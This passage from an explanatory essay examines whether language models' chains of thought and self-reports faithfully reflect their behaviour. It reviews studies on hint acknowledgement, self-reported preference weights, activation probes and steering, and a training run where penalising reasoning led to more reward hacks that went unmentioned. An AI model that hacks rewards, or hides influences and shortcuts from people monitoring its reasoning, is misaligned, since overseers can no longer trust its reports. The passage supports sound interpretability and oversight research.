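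The higher rates don't necessarily mean that newer models are more candid. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues reported acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and may also have tested a different version of the model.

Some of the unacknowledged switches could have happened by chance, because Young ran each question only once with each hint and once without. The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the options, yet 186 switches followed it. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "you chose this before" hint also happened by chance, and none of those responses mentioned the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

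In a rougher keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because the prompt asked the models to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced it. Still, someone who reads only the final reply would miss most of these influences.

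Models may also be less likely to acknowledge helpful hints than harmful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Models that can report their own weights

Hint tests measure what models volunteer, but they may be able to report more when asked directly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on choices made by 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth choosing between two flats. The options always differed in five attributes, and each agent chose the one with the higher total:

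$$\omega_1 a_1 + \omega_2 a_2 + \omega_3 a_3 + \omega_4 a_4 + \omega_5 a_5$$

Here $a_i$ is an option's score on attribute $i$, and $\omega_i$ is the weight the agent gives that attribute, drawn at random between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, he likes bright flats with low ceilings and cares twice as much about the light.

The training examples contained the agents' choices but never their weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used those to estimate how heavily the models weighted each attribute. They asked the models to report their weights in separate conversations, so the models couldn't infer the weights from the choices they had made. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the estimated ones.

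| Model tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights. After GPT-4o was trained on correct reports for half of the agents, this share rose to about 55% for the other half. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and the original models' near-zero correlations confirm this.

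Training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't taught the models, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation observed in people. The improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because if a model's idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would buy comes from general knowledge, it can use the same knowledge to guess the weights.

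A model that can describe a preference it was trained to have may not have looked inward, since the same training may have taught it the description. One way to test for self-knowledge is to see whether a model can describe itself better than another model can. In a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own outputs did so better than other models could. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) extends this comparison to models' internal representations and mechanisms.

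The models' reports in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment were fairly accurate but could not have affected the choices, which the models made in separate conversations. The task was also easier than listing assumptions, because the models only had to rate five attributes given in the question, whereas a model listing its assumptions has to identify them first.

### Assumptions in the activations

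A written assumption might also correspond to something inside the model. Cheng and colleagues tested this with the scores models had given for what users wanted, such as emotional support or validation. They trained probes that could predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models processing the user's message, so the relevant information was present before the model wrote any list.

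On average, the probes explained 64% of the variation in the scores for the 70-billion-parameter model and 50% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's probes did best on emotional support, at 91%.

The probes may have been detecting features of the message rather than an assumption the model had made about the user. Many of them used scores written by GPT-4o or Gemini, and Llama's activations could predict those too. Probes for the larger model reached between 0.81 and 0.85 at telling high scores from low ones, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own scores gave the best result, but the small range suggests that most of what the probes detected wasn't specific to the model that wrote the list.

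Cheng and colleagues then used the probes' directions to steer the models and test whether this information affected their replies. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support" made replies more validating and less direct, and weakening them did the opposite. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made the model slightly less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

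Steering with these directions reduced sycophancy about as much as steering with probes trained on sycophancy itself, and it harmed the replies less. An automatic score of reply quality fell by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% with the sycophancy probes.

Strengthening the assumption "the user wants objectivity" made replies more indirect, perhaps because the model became less willing to give an opinion. A user who saw this assumption at the top of a list would probably expect a blunter reply.

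The effects were small and inconsistent on factual questions and Cancer-Myth questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that changing an assumption about the user can't supply medical knowledge the model lacks.

They also caution that their results don't establish "a unique internal assumption state". Some other internal factor could cause the effect, or the directions could capture features of language that tend to accompany an assumption. The steering results are good evidence that information related to the listed scores influences how models treat users, but weaker evidence that a model held the particular assumption it wrote down or that its explanation for a score was correct.

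### Explaining a mistake after seeing the answer

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) studied how five recent models and the older GPT-4o explain their mistakes when asked what went wrong. The models read three students' handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had written casually about hockey tickets.

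After each attempt, Lee revealed the writers' ages and asked the model what had led to its choices. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the version with no background information, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The explanations come from this version and two others.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
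| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in its explanations far more often than any other model, but it was also the least accurate and the most confident. Lee concludes that such explanations are better treated as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment.

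That conclusion goes further than the results. DeepSeek's explanation may have been right, since the model attributed the teenager's formal answer to an adult 90% of the time, as a stereotype would predict. A model can describe its bias correctly and still be biased. But DeepSeek could also have inferred the explanation from the correct ages, as an outside observer might, without access to how it had made its choices. Lee counted words beginning with "stereotyp", and that count can't distinguish these possibilities or even show that the model was always criticising itself.

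Each session was independent, so an explanation in one could not improve the choices in another. Lee did test whether a hint given in advance would help, by adding a sentence saying that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student might for a teacher. The hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%. There was no sign that it helped DeepSeek, the model whose explanations most often identified the problem. DeepSeek's accuracy went from 23% to 18%, a difference small enough to be chance.

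The study used only three short texts on one topic, so it can't show how often models make this kind of mistake. Lee suggests a follow-up in which the model explains its error and then, in the same conversation, sees the texts again in a new order. Different texts would make a better test, because the model has already seen the answers for the original three.

### When training changes the explanation but not the behaviour

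Training can make a model stop mentioning something without making it stop doing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, or scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

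Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, gives the full figures for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

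If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model's language would have seen a large improvement even as its behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although it comes from comparing only two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

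A model's statements can also fail to match its behaviour without such a penalty. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The training rewarded the result, so it did little to encourage the models to describe how they got it.

The same could happen to lists of assumptions. If developers reward lists that look careful, a model might learn to write "your friend's estimate could be wrong" while relying on that estimate as much as before.

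Training can also improve accuracy, as it did when Plunkett and colleagues taught models to report their weights. But the researchers had chosen those weights, so they knew what a correct report should contain. Nobody knows that for most of the assumptions a model might list.
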